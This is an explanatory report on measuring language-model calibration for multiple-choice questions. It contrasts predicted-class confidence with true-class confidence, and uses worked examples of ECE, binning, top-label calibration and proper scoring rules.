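# Predicted-class and true-class confidence in measuring calibration on multiple-choice questions

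## What calibration means for a multiple-choice answer

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 80% of the days for which it gave an 80% chance of rain. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and an evaluator can check whether those probabilities match how often the model is right.

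A question with four options yields four probabilities, and the evaluator has to decide which one counts as the model's confidence. The evaluator could use the probability of the option the model chose or the probability of the correct option. These are equal when the model is right and normally differ when it is wrong, so the evaluator's decision affects the size of the reported miscalibration and sometimes its direction.

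People measure calibration to know when they can rely on an answer. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) point out in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* that if a model is calibrated, a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 95% will accept a wrong one at most 5% of the time, and can set this threshold without an answer key. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models built to return a probability for each option, which other programs compare with a threshold. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of its accepted answers to English questions were right. When the same questions were asked in Tamil, only 90% of accepted answers were right on average, because accuracy dropped more than confidence.

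### From scores to option probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Plaut and colleagues print a test question about how nitrogen can return directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere, the Earth's rocky outer layer. The options are (A) lightning, (B) cellular respiration, (C) air pollution and (D) condensation. The prompt tells the model to reply with only a letter, so its logits for "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the start of the reply show how strongly it favors each option.

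The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the sum of the results over all tokens:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Score | e to the power of the score | Share of the whole vocabulary | Rescaled over the four options |
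|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lightning | 5 | 148.4 | 0.580 | 0.644 |
| B, cellular respiration | 3 | 20.1 | 0.078 | 0.087 |
| C, air pollution | 4 | 54.6 | 0.213 | 0.237 |
| D, condensation | 2 | 7.4 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Total | | 230.5 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

In this example, a tenth of the probability is on tokens that are not option letters, such as "The" at the start of a full sentence. Evaluators usually remove it by dividing each letter's probability by the letters' total, here 0.900. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Mariya (2026) applies the softmax to the option letters alone in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, which gives the same result because the vocabulary-wide sum cancels.

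Rescaling can make a large difference. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the total probability that models put on the answer letters. With their final prompt, the average was 0.99 for models trained to follow instructions but only 0.24 for base models, which have had no such training. Without rescaling, a base model's top letter could therefore not average more than 0.24, however strongly the model favored it over the other three. Müller and colleagues concluded that the raw figures mostly reflect whether the model has learned the answer format. Plaut and colleagues nevertheless did not rescale, and took the probability from the softmax over the whole vocabulary.

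Smaller details of the read-out matter too. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on tokenization, reports that most models' calibration error fell, in one case about fourfold, when the space before the answer letter was part of the same token as the letter and nothing else changed. For Jais, an Arabic-centred model, Mariya had to decide whether to count Arabic letters alongside Latin ones. Counting both changed the chosen option on 35% of the Arabic questions but raised accuracy only from 0.297 to 0.308. A calibration figure therefore depends on both the model and how its answers are read. Instead of reading token probabilities, an evaluator can ask the model to write down a probability for each option, as Michael and colleagues did in their main study. Either way, the result is a list of option probabilities that sum to 1.

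### Two numbers that differ only on errors

Here, *m* is the probability the model gives to the option it chose, normally the highest probability on the list, and *t* is the probability it gives to the correct option. On the nitrogen question, the model correctly chose A, lightning, so *m* and *t* are both 0.644.

Suppose a second question produces the same four probabilities, but the answer key marks C. The model again chooses A, so *m* is still 0.644, but *t* is now 0.237, the probability the model gave C. Since *m* is the largest of the four probabilities, *t* can never exceed it. Any difference between the averages of *m* and *t* over a test comes from the questions the model got wrong.

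### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

The study of calibration began in weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote an explanation that the UK Met Office used to give on its website: a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, because the forecast never claimed that rain was certain. What can be wrong is the long run. In general terms, a forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability *p*,

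$$P(\text{event happens} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

Calibration is thus a property of a collection of forecasts, and no single answer can be well or badly calibrated by this definition.

Calibration also differs from accuracy, the share of questions on which the chosen option is correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with a probability of 0.7. The model is right seven times out of ten, which matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it hasn't learned to tell animals apart. A model with 95% accuracy could easily have worse calibration.

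Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Google's PAIR research group gives an example of perfect calibration without discrimination. If it rains on half the days of the year, a daily forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Plaut and colleagues describe the opposite case, a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error.

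The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. Discrimination and calibration don't always improve together in real models either. Across 14 chat models, Plaut and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (−0.21).

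*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an article on the conference site ICLR Blogposts, argues that a medical system needs discrimination to pick out doubtful cases for a doctor, although calibration is commonly said to be necessary for this. Calibration lets the hospital choose the confidence cut-off, and predict the error rate above it, without first collecting cases with known answers. That seems right, and it is a narrower benefit than papers on calibration often suggest.

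### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of miscalibration is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. The gap is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that average stated confidence in the favoured answer was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a signed gap of 9 percentage points.

An average like this can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on some questions can partly cancel underconfidence on others. In one of their tests, the models predicted a person's age at death and gave a probability that the prediction was within a given number of years of the true age. The models' confidence averaged 34.2% on the hardest version, where the true chance of success was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the easiest, where it was 92.0%.

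The usual remedy is binning, in which the evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins of similar stated probability and compares the forecasts with the outcomes in each bin. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues reprints an early example, 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The third column below is a calculation added for this report, which treats every forecast as the midpoint of its range.

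| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 3.30 | 4 |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7.75 | 7 |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6.30 | 6 |
| 40–49% | 15 | 6.75 | 8 |
| 50–59% | 13 | 7.15 | 8 |
| 60–69% | 15 | 9.75 | 11 |
| 70–79% | 7 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 80–89% | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 90% and above | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Total | 123 | 48.05 | 52 |

A reliability diagram plots such a table. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis the observed frequency, with one point or bar for each bin. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the event happened less often than forecast (overconfidence, if the event is a correct answer), and points above it mean that it happened more often. Most of Hallenbeck's points lie a little above the diagonal.

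Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|, \qquad \text{conf}(b) = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} c_i$$

There are $n$ items, $n_b$ of them in bin $b$; acc(*b*) is the share of items in the bin that turned out right (for the weather, the share of days with rain), and $c_i$ is the confidence attached to item $i$. In the rain table, the absolute differences between the last two columns add up to 6.05 days, and dividing by 123 gives an ECE of 0.049. The signed gap is (48.05 − 52) / 123, or −0.032. It is closer to zero because the forecasts were slightly too high in two bins and too low in the rest.

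The ECE depends on the width of the bins. With only two bins, split at 50%, the ECE of the same forecasts drops to 0.032 because errors in opposite directions now cancel inside the lower bin. Very narrow bins hold too few items to give a reliable frequency. Du and colleagues and Mariya both use 15 bins of equal width, Michael and colleagues use ten bins plus a separate one for a stated probability of exactly 1, and Plaut and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of items.

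ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. In Mariya's results, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's miscalibration on English medical questions was overconfidence. The model had a mean confidence of 0.948 and an accuracy of 0.561, a signed gap of 0.387. Its ECE was 0.386, which is lower than the gap only because of rounding.

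A low ECE does not show that the confidence scores are informative. Mariya also applied temperature scaling, which divides all the option scores by one fitted number before the softmax. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. The ECE of Jais on Arabic questions fell from 0.308 to 0.042. But Jais then had about the same confidence on almost every question, with 98% of its confidences in two bins near 0.3, close to its overall accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.579, where 0.5 is chance.

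A daily rain forecast gives one probability for one event, so the meaning of $c_i$ in the ECE formula is clear. A four-option question has four probabilities, so an evaluator must choose what to enter. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a standard reference for the formula, uses *m*, the probability of the predicted answer, and the studies above do the same. An evaluator could instead use *t*, the probability of the correct answer, or enter all four probabilities and compare each with whether that option is correct. The two invented questions from earlier show that the choice matters. Accuracy on the pair is 0.5. The mean of *m* is 0.644, which makes the model overconfident by 0.14, while the mean of *t* is 0.44, which makes it underconfident by 0.06 on the same answers.

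## Confidence as the probability of the predicted answer

Most studies of calibration on multiple-choice questions use *m*, the probability of the option the model chose. The event being forecast is then "this answer is correct". A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every value of *p*,

$$P(\text{chosen option is correct} \mid m = p) = p$$

For example, the model should correctly answer 80% of the questions with *m* = 0.8. Guo and colleagues set out this condition for image and document classifiers. They measure miscalibration as the expected distance between the two sides of the equation. ECE estimates this distance from binned answers.

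This definition uses the answer key only to check whether the chosen option was correct. If it was wrong, it doesn't matter which option was correct or how much probability the model gave that option. If a model chose A with a probability of 0.644 on the nitrogen question, its error would count the same whether the correct answer was C (0.237) or D (0.032).

*m* is the largest of *K* probabilities that sum to 1, so it is at least 1/*K*, or 0.25 when there are four options. A model that scores 15% on a set of four-option trick questions is therefore overconfident by at least 10 percentage points, whatever probabilities it gives.

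The condition has several names, including confidence calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls it top-class calibration and describes it as the most natural extension of calibration from two classes to many. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) gives the same definition, along with a variant that bins the probability of every class.

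### From binary classifiers to question answering

*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) presented a method for correcting the probabilities of binary classifiers, which sort items into two classes. Guo and colleagues credit the paper with expected calibration error (ECE). A binary classifier needs to return only one probability, such as the probability that a scan shows a tumour, because the probability of the other class is 1 minus that number.

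With more classes, researchers have to choose which probability to test. Guo and colleagues chose the highest softmax probability and called it the confidence. They were thinking of systems that act on their own predictions. For example, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they found that a five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

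Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, applied the same condition to T5, BART and GPT-2, three early language models that generate answers. For each option, they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in its text, then divided the product by the sum of the products for all the options. They took the highest result as the model's confidence. One question asked which process produces oxygen and sugar. To two decimal places, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00. After further training to improve its calibration, T5 gave "photosynthesis" 0.83 and "respiration" 0.14.

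Jiang and colleagues concluded that the original models were poorly calibrated and often overconfident, partly because the probability of an option's text depends on its wording. In a question about a man who had practised for his driving test for months, the correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. They tried adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option. Most of the later studies here avoid this problem by using the probability of the option's letter instead.

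In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) grouped GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam by the probability of the selected answer letter. In a group with an average confidence of 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

### Calculating ECE on ten answers

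Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions. The table sorts its answers into bins 0.2 wide. A value on a boundary goes in the lower bin, following Guo and colleagues. The lowest bin, from 0 to 0.2, is empty because *m* is at least 0.25.

| Bin | *m* for each answer | Mean *m* | Accuracy | Mean *m* minus accuracy | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.36 (wrong) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
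| 0.4–0.6 | 0.44 (right), 0.56 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64 (right), 0.70 (right), 0.76 (right) | 0.70 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.84 (right), 0.88 (right), 0.92 (wrong), 0.96 (right) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

Weighting the size of each difference by the bin's share of the answers gives:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.1 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.186$$

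The signed gap is much smaller, at 0.006, since mean confidence is 0.706 and accuracy is 0.7. The underconfidence in the third bin nearly cancels the overconfidence in the first and last.

The second bin has a difference of zero even though it contains one right answer at 0.44 and one wrong answer at 0.56. With bins 0.1 wide, these two answers would be in separate bins, and the ECE of all ten answers would rise to 0.354. A real test would need far more than ten answers.

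### Which probability to read

The definition does not specify whether to take *m* from the whole vocabulary or rescale it over the options. The choice matters most for models that often begin their response with something other than an option letter, and how often they do so depends on the prompt as well as the model. Müller and colleagues tried four prompt formats. One gave detailed instructions to reply with a letter, and another showed only three worked examples and then the question, followed by "The correct answer is". Switching from the instructions to the examples reduced the total probability on the letters from 0.99 to 0.36 in instruction-tuned models, but raised it from 0.24 to 0.59 in base models.

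The researchers had thought that the unscaled values might reflect general uncertainty about a question, but they dropped the idea after seeing these results. They also found that rescaling greatly improved the calibration of a Mistral base model. Rescaling seems the better default for comparing models on multiple-choice questions. Someone who deploys a model may still want to know how often it fails to give a letter, but that rate is easier to report separately.

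Some evaluators restrict the output to the option letters instead. Nori and colleagues added 25 to the logit of every option letter, which multiplies each letter's weight in the softmax by about 72 billion. This has nearly the same effect as rescaling, because other tokens are left with almost no probability and the letters keep their proportions to one another. Commercial models can also limit which probabilities evaluators see. Michael and colleagues could see only GPT-4o's five most likely tokens and gave any missing option a probability of zero. After rescaling, this can make *m* slightly too high, but not too low.

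The evaluator must also decide what counts as the model's answer. Guo and colleagues take the class with the highest probability, but a chatbot often samples its answer in proportion to the probabilities. On the nitrogen question, such a chatbot would answer A 64.4% of the time and C 23.7% of the time. If the evaluator used the probability of the sampled option as the confidence, the average confidence would be the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.48, instead of 0.644. Either rule can give a valid test if the evaluator takes the confidence and the accuracy from the same answer, rather than combining the highest probability with the accuracy of sampled answers.

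A similar question arises when a model writes out its own probabilities. Michael and colleagues asked for both a chosen letter and a probability for every option. They scored the option with the highest stated probability and gave partial credit for ties.

### Token probabilities and stated numbers

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with models that don't expose their token probabilities. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The calibration errors were similar, though slightly lower for stated confidence in most cases. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence.

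Stated numbers are coarser than token probabilities, however. On the age-at-death questions, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and models trained to reason before answering did so in 61%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Because so many answers share the same stated number, details such as whether 0.90 belongs to the bin above or below it can affect many of them.

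Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, a much less favourable result than Michael and colleagues reported. But their models had a different task, which was to write a long argument about whether one particular option was correct, then give a single probability that this judgement was right. Michael and colleagues asked for a short argument and a probability for each option. Having to divide 100% among competing answers may make a model consider the alternatives, though neither study tested this. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat "stated confidence" as one method.

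### When the model reasons first

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer letter mostly measures whether it will repeat its conclusion. If it has just written "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost certain to give C next, however doubtful the argument was. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare the calibration of token probabilities and stated numbers as a main analysis, but they moved the comparison to an appendix when they noticed this effect.

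*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a way around the problem for Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model. On two of the test sets, the researchers cut the reasoning text off at 95% and added a request for the model's current answer as a single token. They then read the probabilities of the options, applied temperature scaling, and took the probability of the chosen option. The model had settled on an answer by this point, so the method may not remove the whole effect. The result also depends on where the evaluator cuts the text, because a cut at 50% would measure the model's confidence while it is still working on the question.

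The effect varies in strength between models. Müller and colleagues measured confidence at the final letter, after the reasoning had ended. The gpt-oss models and Magistral settled on an option early, and nearly all the probability ended up on one letter. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options and left some probability on the alternatives. These two models were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the companies haven't published enough detail to check.

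Even getting a final letter can take intervention. Magistral often reasoned without end, and it gave no usable letter on 8,604 of 25,316 questions. Müller and colleagues cut its reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, removed any unfinished sentence, and added a statement that it should now reply with one letter. This reduced the number of unusable answers to 123. Magistral's confidence values therefore come from interrupted reasoning, which matters when comparing them with those of other models.

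Changing the prompt alone seems to do less. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that asking reasoning models, which reason at length anyway, to think step by step or work in several stages improved neither their accuracy nor their calibration on average.

### Two applications from 2026

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Three sets have four or five options per question: science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension from the SAT (a US college admission test), and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the US law school admission test). The other three contain true-or-false questions, the age-at-death predictions, and prewritten answers for the models to rate. The models don't choose an answer in the last set, so their confidence there is not *m*.

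On the multiple-choice sets, confidence was the probability the model stated for the option it chose. The researchers kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response. The figures below are averages of their per-model results.

| Question set | Options | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 5 | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.5 | 0.30 |
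| SAT reading | 4 | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 | 0.15 |
| SciQ | 4 | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 | 0.07 |

The models were overconfident on the hardest set and underconfident on the two easier ones. Psychologists call this well-known pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing less than accuracy as questions get harder. The averages fit this explanation, since accuracy differs by 38 points between the LSAT and SciQ but confidence differs by only 7.

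The LSAT average of 58.6% is misleading in one respect, because no model scored near it. Four models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o had a mean confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%, which gave it an ECE of 0.50. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same confidence, 82%, but an accuracy of 97%. It was underconfident on all three sets, with confidence between 76% and 83% and accuracy between 97% and 98%. The claim that models are overconfident on hard questions is therefore wrong for o3, at least on questions of this difficulty. The LSAT set has only 86 questions, so small differences in its results mean little.

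In their first experiment, Müller and colleagues measured confidence as the token probability of the most likely answer letter, after rescaling. They gave base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models 25,316 questions from four sets, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science, with three worked examples in each prompt. Calibration error was substantially higher on arithmetic and graduate-level science than on general knowledge.

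Instruction tuning was associated with worse calibration in most model families. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question. Mistral's models were the main exception. The comparison is observational, so it cannot establish which part of the training was responsible.

If *m* is 0.99 on every question, ECE is the distance between 0.99 and the accuracy. It is 0.09 for a model that gets 90% right and 0.39 for one that gets 60% right. The more accurate model looks better calibrated, although its confidence is no more informative.

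Müller and colleagues go further and argue that these models have lost the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so temperature scaling cannot repair them. This is true if the probabilities are exactly constant. But small differences between values that round to 1.00 can still help separate right answers from wrong ones, and Plaut and colleagues found that chat models' probabilities predicted correctness despite poor calibration. An evaluator should check AUROC before concluding that the information is lost.

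In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 longer responses from 12 models and compared several sources of confidence. Agreement among ten responses to the same prompt was the best calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, however, they asked about each option separately and treated confidence as the probability that the judgement about that option was right. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. The calibration errors from this experiment are therefore not comparable with those for a choice among four options.

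### What pooling can hide

Suppose a model has 80% confidence on every question and picks A and B equally often. It is right 90% of the time when it picks A and 70% of the time when it picks B. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it meets the predicted-class definition and its ECE is zero, even though it is underconfident when it picks A and overconfident when it picks B.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object that the standard definition ignores the predicted label, even though a user always sees it together with the confidence. They imagine a patient who is told that her most likely disease has a probability of 0.6. If the system is calibrated only in the standard sense, 60% of all patients given any diagnosis at 0.6 have the disease they were diagnosed with. But she wants to know how many of the patients given *her* diagnosis at 0.6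 have that disease.

Their alternative, top-label calibration, requires the condition to hold separately for every predicted label *k*:

$$P(\text{chosen option is correct} \mid m = p,\ \text{chosen option} = k) = p$$

The corresponding error, top-label ECE, groups answers by label as well as by confidence. In the example with A and B, the error is 0.1 for each letter, so top-label ECE is 0.1. Gupta and Ramdas give a more extreme example in which confidence is always 0.6 and accuracy is 20% for one label and 100% for the other. Standard ECE is again zero, but top-label ECE is 0.4. With the same confidence bins, top-label ECE is never smaller than standard ECE, because splitting a group can only reveal errors that had cancelled out. Some papers use "top-label ECE" to mean standard ECE.

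They also found the problem in real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they examined the predictions that a ResNet-50 network made with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. The average confidence was 0.545, and the overall accuracy was almost the same. But accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, top-label ECE was often two to three times the standard ECE.

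They correct the confidence separately for each predicted label, using histogram binning. This method sorts a separate set of labelled examples into bins by confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy observed there. For comparison, they tested an older version that corrects the probability of every class and then rescales them to sum to 1. The table gives the range over four networks. The worst-case error is the largest error for any combination of label and confidence.

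| Method | CIFAR-10, top-label ECE | CIFAR-10, worst case | CIFAR-100, top-label ECE | CIFAR-100, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.023–0.029 | 0.275–0.771 | 0.103–0.127 | 0.273–0.436 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022–0.027 | 0.227–0.771 | 0.103–0.121 | 0.231–0.300 |
| Histogram binning for each predicted label | 0.018–0.021 | 0.071–0.107 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.257–0.291 |
| Older histogram binning | 0.012–0.020 | 0.140–0.411 | 0.070–0.093 | 0.266–0.397 |

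The new method greatly reduced the worst-case error on CIFAR-10. The older version had lower average error on both sets, and on CIFAR-100 the new method's average error was higher than with no correction. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that the new method had too few examples of some classes. They fitted the corrections on 5,000 images, about 50 for each of the 100 classes, and divided these further among 15 bins. Their method of estimating ECE also put histogram binning at a slight disadvantage. Even so, the results support their way of measuring calibration more strongly than their way of correcting it.

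The objection applies less directly to multiple-choice questions because option letters, unlike the names of diseases, change meaning from one question to the next. If option A is "lightning" in one question, someone who receives that answer has no particular reason to care how often the model is right when it picks A. Checking each letter is still a useful test for position bias, the tendency of some models to favour certain letters regardless of content. This check doesn't need a large test, since 1,000 questions give about 250 answers per letter if the model uses all four equally. True-or-false labels do keep their meaning, so the objection applies in full to those questions.

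For most multiple-choice tests, it is more important to separate the questions by subject. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) reports that ECE over all subjects together was lower than ECE in most of the individual subjects, because the errors partly cancelled. The results of Michael and colleagues show the same effect. If their three multiple-choice sets are weighted equally, average confidence is 85.7% and average accuracy is 83.1%. The gap is less than 3 points, although the models were overconfident by 25 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 12 on the reading questions.

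## Confidence as the probability of the true answer

An evaluator who has the answer key can replace *m* with *t*, the probability the model gave to the correct option. In a formula, the change is small enough to miss. Michael and colleagues write $C_i(k)$ for the model's confidence that option $k$ is correct on question $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the option the model chose, and $y_i$ for the correct option. They average the model's confidence in the option it chose. Removing the hat from one symbol gives the average of *t* instead:

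$$\text{mean of } m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} C_i(\hat{y}_i), \qquad \text{mean of } t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} C_i(y_i)$$

Someone using the model can't see *t*, because finding it requires knowing the correct answer. An evaluator can calculate it for every question on a test, and could turn it into a supposed calibration figure in three ways:

- Sort the questions into bins by *t* and compare the mean of *t* in each bin with the accuracy there. This is the ECE formula with *t* in place of *m*.
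- Compare the mean of *t* with the accuracy on the whole test, as in the signed gap.
- Compare *t* with 1, on the grounds that the correct option is certain to be correct, and average the shortfall.

A perfectly calibrated model can do badly on all three.

### A calibrated model that looks underconfident

Suppose a model answers many four-option questions and gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 every time. The option given 0.7 is correct on 70% of the questions, and each of the others is correct on 10%. Every probability matches how often that option is correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE, calculated from *m*, is zero.

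When the model is right, *t* is 0.7. When it is wrong, the correct option is one of those with a probability of 0.1, so *t* is 0.1. Binning by *t* therefore puts all the right answers in one bin and all the wrong answers in another.

| *t* | Share of questions | Accuracy | *t* minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

$$\text{binned error} = 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

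An ECE of 0.24 would normally indicate serious miscalibration. The model also looks underconfident by 18 percentage points over the whole test, because the mean of *t* is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52 while accuracy is 0.70. A developer who raised the model's confidence to correct this would make it overconfident.

The same two measures can also give a perfect result to a badly overconfident model. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 1 but is right on only half the questions. Its ECE is 0.5 when calculated from *m*. But both measures based on *t* are zero, because *t* is 1 on every question the model gets right and 0 on every question it gets wrong. This matches the accuracy in both bins, and the mean of *t* is 0.5, the same as the overall accuracy.

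### Why grouping by *t* fails

A calibration test groups forecasts by something the forecaster stated before the outcome was known, but grouping by *t* uses the outcome itself. In weather forecasting, this would mean sorting days by the probability the forecaster gave to the weather that occurred. If the forecaster always gave an 80% chance of rain, every rainy day would go into the 0.8 group and every dry day into the 0.2 group. It would then rain on 100% of the days in the 0.8 group, even if the forecaster was perfectly calibrated.

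With multiple-choice questions, *t* often determines whether the model was right. If *t* is above 1/2, the model must have chosen the true answer, because the other options share less than 1/2 between them. If *t* is below 1/*K*, the model must have chosen another option, because *m* is never below 1/*K*. On a four-option test, accuracy is therefore always 100% in bins above 0.5 and always 0% in bins below 0.25. This gives every reliability diagram drawn from *t* a step shape, and models can differ in accuracy only in the bins between 0.25 and 0.5.

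The mean of *t* is the accuracy to expect if a chatbot samples its answers in proportion to the option probabilities, because its chance of answering each question correctly is then exactly *t*. The calibrated model above would get 52% of the questions right by sampling and 70% by always choosing its top option. The 18-point gap is the accuracy lost by sampling, and it doesn't measure whether 0.7 was the right level of confidence.

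This also explains why the error usually goes in the same direction for well-calibrated models. If all the option probabilities are calibrated together, the expected value of *t* on a question is the sum of their squares. Each probability is at most *m*, so

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le m \sum_k p_k = m$$

and the expected accuracy is *m*. The model looks underconfident unless it divides its probability equally among the options it hasn't ruled out, for example by giving 0.5 to each of two options.

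Overconfidence, however, is hard to detect this way. On a wrong answer, *t* cannot exceed 1/2, so the mean of *t* can exceed accuracy by at most half the error rate. For a model with 70% accuracy, that limit is 15 points, compared with 30 points for the mean of *m*.

### Comparing *t* with 1

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models on multiple-choice microeconomics questions. It describes ECE as comparing the probability of the model's top answer with "the actual probability of the correct answer, which in our case is 1". Taken literally, this would count any confidence below 1 as an error, even on questions where lower confidence was justified.

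However, their formula is the standard one, which uses the top token's probability as the confidence. Their ECE is therefore based on *m*, and only the description is loose. They report the mean of *t* separately as "expected probability assignment", but they list it as a calibration metric alongside ECE and the Brier score.

A higher value is supposed to be better on this metric, and the shortfall from 1 is the error. This makes it a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The mean of *t* is called the linear score, and it isn't proper. If the real chances are $q_k$ and the reported probabilities are $p_k$, the expected score is

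$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \sum_k q_k\, p_k$$

This is an average of the real chances, weighted by the reported probabilities. It is highest when all the weight is on the most likely option. The calibrated model above would raise its score from 0.52 to 0.70 by giving that option a probability of 1 every time.

Log loss also depends only on *t*, but it equals −ln *t*. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give it as an example of a strictly proper rule. Raising the top probability from 0.97 to 1 lowers the loss only slightly when the model is right, but makes the loss infinite when the model is wrong.

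The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. It can also be written in terms of *t*:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2 = 1 - 2t + \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if option $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Without the last term, this would be the linear score, since the best strategy would be to maximize the expected value of *t*. The last term grows as the probabilities become more extreme, which cancels the benefit of exaggerating. Raman and colleagues divide the sum by the number of options.

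The table shows the expected scores for four possible reports when the real chances are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Higher is better for the linear score, while lower is better for log loss and the Brier score.

| Probability on the top option | Probability on each other option | Linear score (mean *t*) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
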